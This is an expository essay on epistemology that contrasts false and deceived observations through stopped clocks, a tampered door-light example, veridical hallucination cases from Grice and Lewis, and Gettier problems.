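# False observations and deceived observations: being right for the wrong reasons and wrong for the right reasons

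## False observations and deceived observations

A false observation is one whose content does not match the world. A deceived observation is one whose content comes from a process that somebody set up to mislead, and that content may be true or false. The two usually occur together, because people who mislead others mostly want them to believe something false. But a liar who has the facts wrong may tell the truth by accident, and a good instrument that nobody has tampered with will occasionally give a wrong reading. Such cases matter in epistemology, the study of knowledge and the grounds of belief, because they leave people with true beliefs they were lucky to get or false beliefs they could hardly have avoided.

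We can ask of any observation whether it is true and what produced it. We answer the first question by comparing the observation's content with the world, and the second by tracing that content back through the instrument or witness to whatever determined it.

An "observation" here is what an observer's senses or instruments report about the world before the observer infers anything from it. A thermometer reading of 4°C is an observation, while the conclusion that the milk will keep is an inference. The distinction matters because someone can infer a truth from false observations. Lecture notes from MIT on the philosopher Timothy Williamson describe Barry, the victim of a massive hoax. His teacher tells the class that San Francisco is the state capital, everyone he asks confirms it, and his classmates hack his computer so that he cannot reach websites that would correct him. The capital is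 actually Sacramento. If Barry infers from "San Francisco" that the capital's name begins with "S", he is right, even though everything he saw and heard on the matter was false.

### The stopped clock

The stopped clock, the standard example of a true reading from a process that no longer works, began as a joke. The Word Histories web article *even a stopped clock is right twice a day* (2021) traces the saying to the essayist Joseph Addison, who wrote in *The Spectator* of 28 July 1711 that country people should keep to one style of dress instead of chasing fashion. He reasoned that the fashion would eventually come round to them, just as a stopped clock is sure to be right once in twelve hours.

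Bertrand Russell used the example of a stopped clock in *Human Knowledge* (1948) and again in *My Philosophical Development* (1959), where he describes "a clock which has stopped but which I believe to be going". He happens to look at it when it shows the right time. Russell says that he then has a true belief about the time, but not knowledge. Hetherington (2018), in *Knowing What Knowing Is*, adds specific times to the example. Someone walks past a wall clock at 9:12, looks up and believes that it is 9:12, but the clock stopped at 9:12 the day before. If they had looked a minute later, they would have formed the same belief, and it would have been false.

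Russell wanted the clock only as a counterexample to the view that true belief is knowledge, so he did not try to show that the person had good grounds for the belief, as Griffin (2015) points out in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*. Griffin easily adds such grounds by supposing that the clock has just come back from a repairer, who gave an assurance that it was in perfect order. With these grounds, the belief is justified, but only luck makes it true. (Such cases are named after Edmund Gettier, who made them famous in 1963.) The belief differs from a lucky guess, because the person has done what everybody does to find out the time. Lipton (2006), answering a question about someone who correctly calls "snake eyes" before a roll of the dice, says that the guess is true but seems to lack justification.

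Stepney (2012) argues in *stopped clock is never right* that a stopped clock is wrong even at the minute when it shows the correct time. Stepney treats a clock as a simple computer: somebody sets it, it runs, and somebody reads off the answer. At a conference in Toulouse, Stepney wore a watch still set to UK time, an hour behind, and got the correct time by adding an hour. A watch that loses a minute every hour is also usable with a suitable correction. A stopped clock cannot be corrected, because the reader would have to add a different amount at every moment and would need a second clock to know how much.

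A clock that stopped at 9:12 shows the correct time at 9:12, and anyone who reads it then in the ordinary way forms a true belief. Stepney therefore goes too far in concluding that a stopped clock is never right, not even by coincidence. It seems better to say that the reading is true even though the process behind it no longer works.

Lewis Carroll's *The Two Clocks* shows the problem with asking only whether an observation is true. It offers a choice between a stopped clock and one that loses a minute a day. The losing clock is right about once every two years, because it must lose 720 minutes before it shows the correct time again. The stopped clock is right twice a day, so it gives far more true readings, but nobody would choose it. Carroll jokingly advises the owner of a clock stopped at eight to watch it closely, because the moment it is right, it will be eight o'clock.

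Carroll's trick depends partly on counting only perfect readings. If an error of five minutes is allowed, the losing clock is good for five days after each setting, while the stopped one is good for about twenty minutes a day. Whatever the tolerance, the losing clock is useful because its reading would have been correspondingly different had the time been different. Philosophers call this relation counterfactual dependence. The stopped clock lacks it even at 9:12, when its reading is correct.

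### Noise, faults, tampering and deception

Readings can go wrong through noise, faults or tampering. Noise is random error in a process that otherwise responds to the world, such as static on a line. A fault is an unintended breakdown that stops the process from responding, as in the stopped clock. Tampering is deliberate interference with an instrument or with the signal that reaches it.

Engineers use "fault" more broadly than this report does. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) apply it to the cause of any error in a system, including noisy input lines, worn-out parts and computer viruses. They separate malicious faults, which somebody introduces to cause harm, from nonmalicious ones. This report draws the same line between tampering on one side and noise and faults on the other. They also distinguish a system that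 fails with its output stuck at one value from a system that fails by delivering erratic values, which is roughly the difference between a stopped clock and a noisy one.

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *tampering* as an "intentional but unauthorized act" that modifies a system, its intended behaviour or its data. This report uses the term a little more broadly, to include any deliberate interference with a signal. A burglar who holds a magnet next to a magnetic door sensor interferes with its signal, though every component may be unchanged.

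"Deceived" is the awkward word, because in ordinary usage nobody is deceived into believing the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition: to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. On this account "deceive" is a success verb, like "win", so an attempt that produces no false belief is not deception. There are rival definitions, and *Formalizing Deception* attempts a mathematical one, but the traditional definition is enough to show the problem.

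The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall" as a test case. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, tells his interrogators that his comrade Gris is hiding in the cemetery. He believes Gris is with his cousins, but Gris is in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. By the traditional definitions, Ibbieta lied but did not deceive the guards about where Gris was. Still, any account of how they came to their true belief has to mention that Ibbieta was trying to mislead them. Calling their observation "deceived" describes where it came from and leaves open whether it was true. Ibbieta tampered with nothing, so an observation can be deceived without tampering. Tampering is also not always deception, since a vandal who smashes a sensor may not care what anyone believes.

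### A door and a light

Suppose a light in a guardroom shows whether a door is shut. Over 1,000 nights, the door is shut on 800 and open on 200. On 100 of the nights, an intruder fixes the light at "shut". The intruder does this in the afternoon, before knowing whether anyone will leave the door open, so the choice of night is independent of the door's position. The door is shut on 80 of those 100 nights and open on 20. On the other 900 nights the light works, and it is right 95% of the time whether the door is shut or open.

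| State of the light and door | Nights | Light shows "shut" | Light shows "open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working light, door shut | 720 | 684 (true) | 36 (false) |
| Working light, door open | 180 | 9 (false) | 171 (true) |
| Fixed light, door shut | 80 | 80 (true) | 0 |
| Fixed light, door open | 20 | 20 (false) | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 793 | 207 |

The guard sees "shut" on 793 nights. Of these readings, 80 are true but result from the intruder's tampering, 20 are false because of tampering, and 9 are false because of noise. Noise also produces 36 false readings of "open". The 80 deceived readings that are true therefore outnumber the 45 false readings that are due to noise rather than deception.

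A reading can also be more exposed to deception but less likely to be false. "Shut" readings are true on 764 of 793 nights, about 96%, while "open" readings are true on only 171 of 207, about 83%. The door is shut most of the time, so even a small error rate on those nights produces a fair number of false "open" readings. The intruder never produces an "open" reading, so a guard worried only about tampering would trust "open" and doubt "shut", even though "shut" is more often true.

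The fixed light is still no good. Its readings are true 80% of the time because the door is shut 80% of the time, and a guard who always assumed the door was shut would be right just as often. If the guard could identify the deceived readings, it would be right to discard them, even though 80 of them are true, because they carry no information about the door.

If we replace the intruder with a switch that jams at "shut" on 100 nights, again independently of the door's position, every number in the table stays the same. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from a logbook of the light and the door's true position on all 1,000 nights, but they differ in what happens when somebody starts checking.

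Suppose that at ten every evening the guard opens the door, looks at the light, and closes the door again. If the switch has been stuck since the afternoon, the light stays at "shut", so the test exposes the fault on all 100 nights when this happens. Noise also makes a working light fail the test 5% of the time, which produces 45 false alarms in 900 nights. A second test clears nearly all of these if the noise is independent each time. But an intruder who knows about the ten o'clock test can wait and rig the light at five past. The light then works at ten on all 1,000 nights, and noise causes all of the roughly 50 failures. The test detects none of the tampering, yet the guard will feel reassured by it most mornings.

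Testing at random hours would help until the intruder posts a lookout. An intruder can also choose which nights to tamper with, instead of picking them at random. If the door stands open on all 100 tampered nights, every deceived reading is false, and the share of "shut" readings that are false rises from under 4% to about 12%. A switch might also jam more often on nights when the door is open, perhaps because the draught chills it. But a switch has no mechanism for timing its jams to do the most damage or to avoid the hours when a guard is looking.

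One more complication concerns noise. The figure of 95% fits a light that noise flips to the wrong answer on 45 of the 900 working nights. It fits equally well a light that interference takes over completely on 90 nights and sets as if by the toss of a coin, with half of the tosses matching the door. The counts are identical, but in the coin-toss version 45 of the true readings are as lucky as Russell's clock. Noise can therefore produce true readings as well as false ones, and the full set of combinations looks like this:

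| Process behind the reading | True content | False content |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The light shows "shut" because the door is shut | None: a reading that follows the door without error is not false |
| Noisy | Interference sets the light at random and it happens to match the door | The 45 nights when the working light errs |
| Faulty | The clock read at 9:12; the 80 nights when the switch is jammed and the door is shut | The 20 nights when the switch is jammed and the door is open |
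| Deceptive | Ibbieta's lie; the 80 nights when the intruder fixes the light and the door is shut | The 20 nights when the intruder fixes the light and the door is open |

"Right for the wrong reasons" describes every case in the true-content column below the top row. "Wrong for the right reasons" is harder to place, because "reasons" can mean two things. If it means the process that produced the reading, the phrase fits the 45 noisy errors, where the guard relied on a light that was working and usually right. If it means the grounds the guard could cite, the phrase also covers errors the intruder caused. On all 793 nights when the light shows "shut", the guard sees the same signal and knows that the light matches the door on 935 nights in 1,000, so a guard fooled by the intruder can cite everything that a guard misled by static can. Theories of justification disagree about what makes grounds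 good, and therefore about whether the two guards' false beliefs are equally justified.

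## Experience that matches the world by accident

The guard learns about the door from a light, but the same problem can arise when a person relies only on their own eyes. Someone may have an experience exactly like seeing a clock on a shelf, while a clock is there, and still not see it. Philosophers call this a veridical hallucination. It is veridical, or truthful, because it matches the scene, and a hallucination because of how it came about.

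### The Stoic definition

The Stoics, a school founded in Athens around 300 BC, based knowledge on a kind of impression that a person could safely accept. *The Stoic Account of Apprehension* (Nawar, 2014) sets out the three conditions such an impression had to meet: it had to come from something real, carry an accurate stamp of that same thing, and be of a kind that could not have come "from what is not".

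The Stoics noticed that an impression can be true by luck. Sextus Empiricus, a later sceptic who recorded their views, says that delirious and melancholic people sometimes have true impressions, but only "externally and by chance". The Stoics did not accept such impressions as a basis for knowledge. Sextus gives no example, but in *Epistemic Luck in Stoicism*, Stojanović thinks he meant imaginings the mind produced by itself. Nawar uses a similar case to argue that the Stoics must have cared about what caused an impression, because if truth and vividness were enough, anyone who believed a vivid hallucination that happened to be true would count as having grasped the fact.

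The Stoics seem to have added the condition about "what is not" in reply to critics in Plato's Academy, but the criticism continued. Arcesilaus, who led the Academy in the third century BC, argued that no impression could meet the condition (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arcesilaus*, 2005). Even if someone looks closely at an egg, another egg could have given them the same impression, and so could a dream or a fit of madness. If a trustworthy impression must guarantee its own origin, Arcesilaus appears to be right that nobody has one. Modern accounts of seeing also consider what would have happened if the world had been different, but they require less than a guarantee.

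### Grice's clock and pillar

Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, argues that a person can have a clock in view, and it can look to them as if a clock is there, without their seeing the clock. Suppose an expert stimulates the person's cortex, or uses something like post-hypnotic suggestion, to make it look to them as if there is a clock on a shelf, and the shelf happens to have a clock on it. If somebody moved the clock or took it away, the person's impression would stay the same. Grice concludes that the person does not see the clock, because it plays no part in producing the impression.

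His other case involves a mirror rather than brain science. It looks to a man as if there is a pillar of a certain sort at a certain distance in front of him, and there is. But a mirror he doesn't know about hides that pillar and reflects a similar one somewhere else, so he sees the reflected pillar instead. His eyes are working normally, but he is right about the hidden pillar only because it resembles the one he sees.

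Grice concludes from these cases that a person sees an object only if they have an impression that depends causally on some state of affairs involving that object. He treats this condition as necessary but not sufficient, since the impression also depends on the sun and on the person's eyes, which the person does not see. The philosopher H. H. Price had suggested excluding anything that, like the sun, would alter all of a person's visual impressions if it changed. A change in the clock would alter only some of them. Grice answers by imagining several objects on a dark night, each lit by its own torch. If somebody tampers with one torch, only one object looks different, yet a person can see that object without seeing the torch.

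Grice explains the right kind of causation by example. The object must be responsible for the impression in the way that my hand is when I look at it in good light, and he leaves it to specialists to find out what that way is. This works for ordinary eyes but helps less with an unfamiliar device, because a specialist could describe every component and we might still not know whether its wearer sees.

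In a 1981 paper reprinted in Noë and Thompson's *Vision and Mind* (2002), Paul Snowdon questioned whether the cases establish even the causal condition. Snowdon accepts that the person does not see the clock. But a few examples of people who lack the causal link and do not see cannot prove that nobody could see without it. The condition is only a good explanation of the examples, and Snowdon offers another. Perhaps "it looks to him as if there is a clock" is true for one reason when the man sees and for a different reason when he hallucinates. When he sees, the clock itself looks that way to him, and when he hallucinates, it is only as if something did. Seeing would then not be an inner state, shared with hallucination, that happens to have the right cause. This seriously challenges Grice's theory but not his verdicts on the cases, which most philosophers share. *Folk intuitions about the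 causal theory of perception* (Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke, 2017) tested those verdicts on the public.

### The wizard, the light meter and the prosthetic eye

Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, starts from the proposal that a person sees when the scene before their eyes causes a matching visual experience. The experience matches to the extent that its content is correct, and its content is roughly what almost anyone who had it would come to believe about the scene. On this proposal, the person in Grice's example does not see the clock, because the clock does not cause their experience. Lewis then describes cases in which the scene causes a matching experience but the person still does not see it.

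In one case, a wizard casts a spell that makes an onlooker hallucinate at random. By chance, the hallucination matches the scene in front of the onlooker, which consists mostly of the wizard casting the spell. In another, a blind man has electrodes in his brain that can give him an experience of one particular landscape. A light meter on his head turns them on whenever the average brightness in front of him passes a threshold. He happens to be facing just such a landscape on a bright enough day, so his experience matches what is in front of him.

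The light meter case shows that it is not enough for the experience to depend on the scene in some way. The man would not have had the experience on a dark day, so it did depend on the scene. But he would have had the same experience of a landscape if he had been facing a sunlit brick wall.

According to Lewis, some abnormal processes give sight, so abnormality alone cannot explain why the onlooker and the blind man do not see. He imagines a prosthetic eye made of a small television camera, a computer and an array of electrodes in the brain, which together give a blind person experiences that match whatever is in front of the camera. The wearer sees, although hardly any of the usual machinery is involved. If we discovered that a few people's visual systems had always worked on different principles from everyone else's, as AM radio differs from FM, we would still say that they had been seeing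 all along.

How often the process succeeds also doesn't matter. Lewis gives the prosthetic eye a loose wire. Most of the time the wire flops around and the wearer experiences splotches unrelated to the scene, but whenever the wire touches its contact, the eye works perfectly. The wearer sees at those moments, even if there is only ever one. A run of lucky hallucinations, however, might last for years without becoming sight.

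This case is made easier by the splotches, which the wearer can tell from a view of the street. If the loose wire produced convincing streets instead, then on Lewis's account the wearer would still see whenever the wire made contact, but would have no way of knowing when that was. A person can therefore see something without being in a position to trust what they see.

### Lewis's condition

What the prosthetic eye has and the light meter lacks, according to Lewis, is the right pattern of counterfactual dependence, the relation that a stopped clock also lacks. Lewis does not ask for a matching experience with every possible scene. A powerful laser shining into someone's eyes would blind them before they could see it, but that does not stop them from seeing now. He requires a large class of possible scenes, divided into many subclasses so that each scene in the class belongs to exactly one,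 with two properties:

- Any scene in the large class would cause an experience that closely matches it.
- Any two scenes from different subclasses would cause different experiences.

Let *e*(*s*) be the experience that scene *s* would cause. Then *e*(*s*) must closely match *s* for every scene *s* in the class, and must differ from *e*(*t*) whenever *s* and *t* belong to different subclasses.

Lewis adds the requirement of different experiences because of cases like total darkness. An experience of pitch blackness has so little detail that it is accurate for any pitch-dark room, whatever the room contains. If someone could have only that experience, it would match many scenes, but that person could not tell the scenes apart. The subclasses also allow for differences that nobody could see. Two identical eggs can share a subclass, so someone in Arcesilaus's example can still see an egg, even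 if they cannot tell which egg it is.

A very crude prosthetic eye might have four light sensors, one for each quarter of the view, and make its wearer experience each quarter as either bright or dark. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns, so scenes fall into 16 subclasses, each causing its own experience. Every experience correctly shows which quarters are bright and which are dark. The light meter, by contrast, has only two settings, and the landscape it produces is wrong for nearly every scene that triggers it. Lewis says that his condition comes in degrees, depending on how large the class of scenes is, how many subclasses it has and how closely the experiences match the scenes. He adds that rudimentary prosthetic vision may be a borderline case, and the four-sensor eye seems to be one.

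Trimmer (2004), in *An information theoretic approach to veridical hallucination*, replaces Lewis's criteria with criteria from information theory, the mathematics of how much can be learned about a source from its signal. By this measure, the four-sensor eye delivers four bits of information about the scene if its 16 patterns are equally likely. The light meter delivers at most one bit, and an experience that would have been the same for any scene delivers none.

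But we cannot tell from a count of bits whether the scene is influencing the experience. Lewis describes a man whose brain is producing random hallucinations while a fast computer monitors it. The computer predicts each hallucination a few seconds ahead and lights up a screen in front of the man to match. The screen and the experience always agree, so a log of both would look like that of someone with excellent eyesight. If the lights failed, though, the man would go on having the same experiences in front of a blank screen. He does not see the screen, because what it shows has no effect on his experience.

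### Trouble with the wizard

Lewis's condition gives the wrong answer about his own wizard, as he admits in a 1986 postscript (also in Noë and Thompson), where he credits Cliff Landesman with pointing this out. The onlooker's eyes work normally, and most possible scenes have no wizard in them, so all those scenes would cause matching experiences in the normal way. They form a large class with many subclasses. The scene with the wizard also belongs to this class, because it did cause a matching experience, so the onlooker meets Lewis's condition for seeing.

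Lewis still says that the onlooker does not see, because three considerations together outweigh the condition. The process is abnormal, it had very little chance of producing a match, and almost any small change to the scene would have spoiled the match. The third consideration came from John Bigelow, and Lewis calls it the Island Effect because the actual scene is a tiny island of success in a sea of failures, far from the nearest mainland. Lewis thinks these considerations normally only help to rank doubtful cases, but the wizard case is an extreme example of all three.

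This is a patch, and Lewis admits that he judged the case before he had the theory to support it. But Bigelow's point seems to be the important one. What the onlooker would have experienced on a day without wizards has little bearing on whether he can see this wizard. If the wizard had raised the other arm, the onlooker would have had a random hallucination, which almost certainly would not have shown that arm raised. A good test of an observer should therefore start with small changes to the actual scene, then move on to entirely different scenes.

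### The censor

In Lewis's hardest case, a man's eyes are in perfect condition, and the scene in front of him causes a matching experience in the ordinary way. But a censor is standing by to make sure he has exactly this experience. The scene already causes it, so the censor does nothing. If the scene changed in any way, the censor would step in and cause the same experience by other means.

Lewis says that the man is hallucinating. He admits that the case looks just like normal sight, and that if the scene changed and the censor stayed idle, the man's experience would change too. But Lewis thinks we can't assume that the censor would stay idle. It is idle because the scene is the way it is, so when we ask what would happen if the scene were different, we have to allow that the censor might act. The deciding fact for Lewis is that the man cannot tell one scene from another by sight. His experience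 matches the scene only because the scene happens to be the one that the censor wants him to experience.

Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, replies that the man clearly sees, and that most of the people whose intuitions Le Catt consulted agreed. Bruce Le Catt was Lewis's cat. Lewis wrote the article himself, according to Aeon's *Forging Philosophy* (2023). Retraction Watch's *After 35 years, philosophy journal corrects article…by a cat* reports the journal's correction.

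Suppose the censor inspects the scene directly but can interfere only inside the brain, after the signal has passed along the optic nerve. If the scene had been different, the nerve signal would have been different. If the nerve signal alone had been different, the censor would have found nothing to correct in the scene and stayed idle, so the man would have had a different experience. The experience therefore depends on the nerve signal, and the nerve signal depends on the scene, although the experience does not depend on the scene. Le Catt calls this stepwise dependence and argues that it is enough for seeing. The wizard's onlooker and the blind man with the light meter do not have it.

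*Perception as Controlled Hallucination* treats the article as Lewis's admission that he had been wrong about the censor. Lewis's 1986 postscript contradicts this. Writing under his own name, he agrees that stepwise dependence explains why people are inclined to say that the man sees, but still denies that the man sees.

In a more everyday example from Snowdon, a man has taken a drug that would make him hallucinate a clock, and only the noise of a real clock is preventing the hallucination. He sees the real clock, although he would have seemed to see one even if it had not been there. This is a good reason not to test for sight by asking only what would happen if the object were missing. It does not refute Lewis, because the man, unlike someone with a censor, would have noticed if the clock had been red, on another shelf, or showing a different time.

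*Perception as Controlled Hallucination* argues instead that seeing requires a cause that produces the experience through a physical process, such as a transfer of energy. By its account, the censor's victim sees because light from the scene reaches his eyes and produces his experience, and what the censor would have done is irrelevant. The paper supports this view with a reversed case. A machine stimulates a woman's brain so that she seems to see a clock on a shelf, and there is a clock there. A detector in the shelf would switch the machine off if the clock were gone, but it sends no signal while the clock is there. Her experience depends on the clock, but no energy passes from the clock to her experience, so the paper concludes that she does not see the clock.

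The conclusion seems right, but it does not favour production over Lewis's condition. The detector responds only to whether a clock is there, so the woman would have had the same experience if the clock had been a different colour or shown a different time. She fails Lewis's test for much the same reason as the man with the light meter.

To separate the two views, we need a device that responds to the scene in detail but works by withholding signals. One example would be a prosthetic eye whose electrodes are all on by default, with a camera that switches off those for dark parts of the scene. In front of a white wall, the camera sends nothing, so no energy passes from the wall to the wearer's experience. If the wall had black letters on it, it would be odd to say that the wearer sees the letters but hallucinates the white around them. Natural eyes are somewhat similar, since rods and cones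 release less of their chemical transmitter when light falls on them.

According to predictive processing, a theory of the brain, higher levels of the visual system predict incoming signals and lower levels send up only the errors. If that is right, a correct prediction produces no signal from the lower levels, so the productive view implies that much of what we call seeing is veridical hallucination. The paper accepts this even stranger result, which looks more like a reason to doubt the productive view than a fact about vision. Stepwise dependence gives better answers here because it implies that both the censor's victim and the wearer of the default-on eye see.

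### A deceiver who never has to act

In the guardroom example, the intruder can play the censor's role. On 100 of the 1,000 nights, he waits beside the wire with a switch instead of fixing the light in the afternoon. He uses the switch only if the door is open, to hold the light at "shut". Ignoring noise, the guard gets 80 true readings and 20 false ones, the same as when the intruder fixed the light.

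On the 80 nights when the door is shut, however, nobody touches the circuit. The light shows "shut" because the door is shut, and an engineer who examined every part would find nothing wrong. Yet the guard learns nothing about the door from the light on those nights, since it would have shown "shut" even if the door had been open.

Lewis's reasoning counts these 80 readings as deceived, like those of the fixed light, because the intruder's readiness settled in advance what the guard would see. Le Catt's reasoning groups them with the readings of a working light, because the door determined each one through a sound process. It seems best to side with Le Catt about the readings and with Lewis about the light. Tonight's reading came from the door, but the guard still should not rely on the light tonight, and nothing in the history of the reading would reveal that.

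Le Catt adds that it makes no difference whether the censor acts on purpose or is a mechanism that does the job by accident, and reports that Lewis agrees. That is right for a single reading. A crack that would jam the switch at "shut" as soon as the door opened is like the intruder. It doesn't affect the reading while the door stays shut, but it makes the light just as useless.

The guard's ten o'clock test exposes the cracked switch, as it did the jammed one. But the intruder can leave his own switch alone during the test, let the light show "open", and go back to waiting once the guard has closed the door. If nobody opens it again before morning, he has defeated the test and controlled what the guard would see for the rest of the night without doing anything.

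## True beliefs reached in the wrong way

On most nights the guard has a true belief about the door and good grounds for it, whether or not an intruder has been at work. Under one well-known definition, knowledge is justified true belief, so on those nights the guard knows that the door is shut. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) gave two counterexamples to this definition. Philosophers have been proposing repairs ever since, and each repair is a theory of what can go wrong in forming a true belief.

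### Gettier's two cases

Gettier assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumes that if someone is justified in believing P and deduces Q from it, they are justified in believing Q.

In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. His conclusion is true because of the coins in his own pocket, not the ones he counted in Jones's.

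In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, since Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember and has just offered him a ride in one. Smith has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. The Ford turns out to be a rental, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

If Smith is justified in both cases but knows neither conclusion, then justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge. Someone could try to avoid this result by rejecting one of the assumptions. Rejecting the first means requiring grounds that guarantee truth. The evidence of our senses never does that, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* warns that we would lose almost all our knowledge of the world. Rejecting the second would deal with Smith's cases but not with Russell's stopped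 clock, because a person can read the time off a clock without deducing it from any other belief.

Similar cases are much older. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates points out that a clever advocate can talk a jury into a true belief without giving it knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) quotes an example from Dharmottara, an eighth-century Indian philosopher. People looking for water on a hot day see a mirage, walk to the spot, and find water there under a rock. In the fourteenth century, Peter of Mantua imagined someone who sees Plato running and mistakes him for Socrates. The person's belief that Socrates is running is true only because Socrates happens to be running in Rome.

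### Three test cases

Smith's cases are contrived, so it helps to try the repairs on simpler ones. The first is a lucky guess. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dealer asks Dylan which card is on top of a freshly shuffled 32-card deck. Dylan likes jacks, guesses the jack of hearts, and is right.

A person can reach a true belief by accident, as in a version of Russell's stopped clock. The clock has just come back from the repairer, so the person has good grounds for trusting it. It has stopped at 9:12, but the person happens to read it at 9:12 and so gets the time right.

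The deceiver is Ibbieta in Sartre's "The Wall". He sends the officers to look for Gris in the cemetery as a joke, because he wants to watch them buckle their belts and give orders. Meanwhile, Gris has left his cousin's house after an argument. He would have gone to Ibbieta's place, but Ibbieta is under arrest, so he hides in the cemetery. The officers have some grounds for believing Ibbieta, since they have offered him his life for the truth. They are not entirely convinced, and one of them threatens him in case he is fooling them. But let us suppose that they do believe him for the half hour or so before they find Gris and can see for themselves.

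The justification requirement already excludes Dylan, who has no grounds, but not the officers or the person reading the clock.

### No false premise

Smith infers a truth from a falsehood in both of his cases, so an obvious repair is to deny that anyone knows what they have inferred from a falsehood. Michael Clark proposed in 1963 that all of a person's grounds, and the grounds for those grounds, must be true, but this is too strict. Suppose Smith is sitting in a café in Barcelona with Brown and still wrongly believes that Jones owns a Ford. He now has two reasons to believe that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, and the true one is enough by itself. The condition should therefore exclude only falsehoods that the person's justification depends on.

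In that form it is too weak. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* describes Roderick Chisholm's example of someone who looks into a field, sees a dog disguised as a sheep, and believes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is out of sight behind a hill. This person doesn't seem to infer anything, let alone from a falsehood. In an example by Brian Skyrms, a man knows that matches of a certain brand have always lit, and infers from this true evidence that the one in his hand will light too. It is the first defective match the company has ever made, but a freak burst of radiation sets it alight just as he strikes it.

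We could say that these people assume something false, such as that the animal is what it looks like, or that nothing is wrong with the match. But everyone makes many assumptions, and some are bound to be false. The condition therefore needs a rule for which unspoken assumptions count as premises, and nobody has a good one.

The same difficulty arises with the clock. Few people who glance at a clock consider whether it is running, so they rely on a false premise only if an unspoken assumption counts as one. The officers in "The Wall" do consider whether Ibbieta is telling the truth, and their conclusion clearly depends on the false premise that he is. The lie looks worse than the clock only because interrogators are suspicious. Someone who trusted Ibbieta without considering whether he was lying would be in the same position as the person reading the clock.

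Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that repairs of this kind could never work, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out her recipe for defeating them. The recipe starts with a justified false belief that meets whatever condition someone has added, then changes the story so that the belief is true by luck. A successful lie is an ideal starting point, because its victim already has a justified false belief. In Sartre's plot, the lie turns out to be true because Gris has moved to the cemetery. The recipe doesn't work against the remaining repairs, because only true beliefs can meet their conditions, but those repairs have other problems.

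### A causal link

Smith's belief is true because Brown is in Barcelona, but Brown's being there has nothing to do with why Smith holds it. Goldman (1967), in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, thinks this is why Smith lacks knowledge. If Smith had read a letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark, Brown's whereabouts would have helped to cause the belief, and Smith could have known it was true. Goldman therefore holds that knowing a fact requires a suitable causal connection between the fact and the person's belief in it, at least for facts we learn from experience.

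One of his examples is a hoax that happens to support the truth. A mountain erupts, and somebody later removes all the lava. A century later, a man who has never heard of the eruption scatters lava around to make it look as if there had been one. Someone else finds the lava and concludes that the mountain once erupted. The conclusion is true and the evidence for it is good, but the finder doesn't know that the mountain erupted, because the eruption did not lead to the belief. The hoaxer's motive doesn't matter, since the same connection would be missing if the lava had fallen off a builder's cart.

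A causal connection between a fact and a belief is not enough for knowledge, because two errors can cancel out. Goldman imagines a reporter who sees an event and files a story about it. A misprint adds the word "not", so the newspaper denies that the event happened, but a reader overlooks the "not" and forms a true belief. The event caused the belief, but the reader is wrong about how the news arrived. Goldman concludes that to know a fact by inferring it from evidence, a person must also be right about the important steps that connect the evidence to the fact.

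This extra requirement matters for Ibbieta's lie. Because people can know things about the future, Goldman allows a fact and a belief to share a cause, rather than requiring the fact to cause the belief. In Sartre's story they share one, since Ibbieta's arrest both sent Gris to the cemetery and put Ibbieta in front of the officers. But the officers wrongly think the connection runs through Ibbieta's knowledge of the hiding place, so they don't meet the requirement.

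The clock and the guess are simpler failures. The clock broke down yesterday, so its hands no longer depended on the time, and the order of the deck had no influence on Dylan's guess.

### Decoys in the surroundings

In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) abandoned his causal condition because of a case in which nothing is wrong with the observation. Henry is driving through the countryside and points out a barn to his son. The barn is in full view, and Henry has excellent eyesight and time to look carefully. But he has just entered a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. He hasn't come across any of them yet, and the barn he is looking at is real. It causes his belief in the ordinary way, yet Goldman expects most of us to deny that Henry knows it is a barn.

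Goldman's explanation is that knowing something requires being able to tell it apart from the relevant alternatives. Any barn could conceivably be a fake, but in this district that possibility is relevant. He admits that he cannot say in general what makes an alternative relevant. It is unclear, for example, whether the possibility would still be relevant if all the fakes were in Sweden.

Henry's observation is neither false nor deceived. If he still lacks knowledge, then things an observer never looks at can keep a sound observation from giving knowledge. Later versions of the story often add a swindler, such as a farmer who wants to seem richer than he is. Goldman gives no motive and doesn't need one, because Henry would have been just as likely to go wrong if a storm had torn away everything but the fronts of the other barns.

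Gilbert Harman's assassination example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, depends on deception. A political leader is shot dead. His associates fear a coup, so they announce on television that the bullet killed a secret service man instead. Jill misses the broadcast and reads the true story in a newspaper, because a reporter had phoned it in before the announcement. Harman says she doesn't know that the leader is dead, because she has simply missed the misleading evidence that everybody else has, but other philosophers disagree.

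Jill seems to be in a better position than Henry. If she had seen the broadcast, she would have wondered what to believe, whereas if Henry had looked at one of the fakes, he would have believed something false. She was lucky to get her evidence, but that kind of luck is usually harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle can still learn from it.

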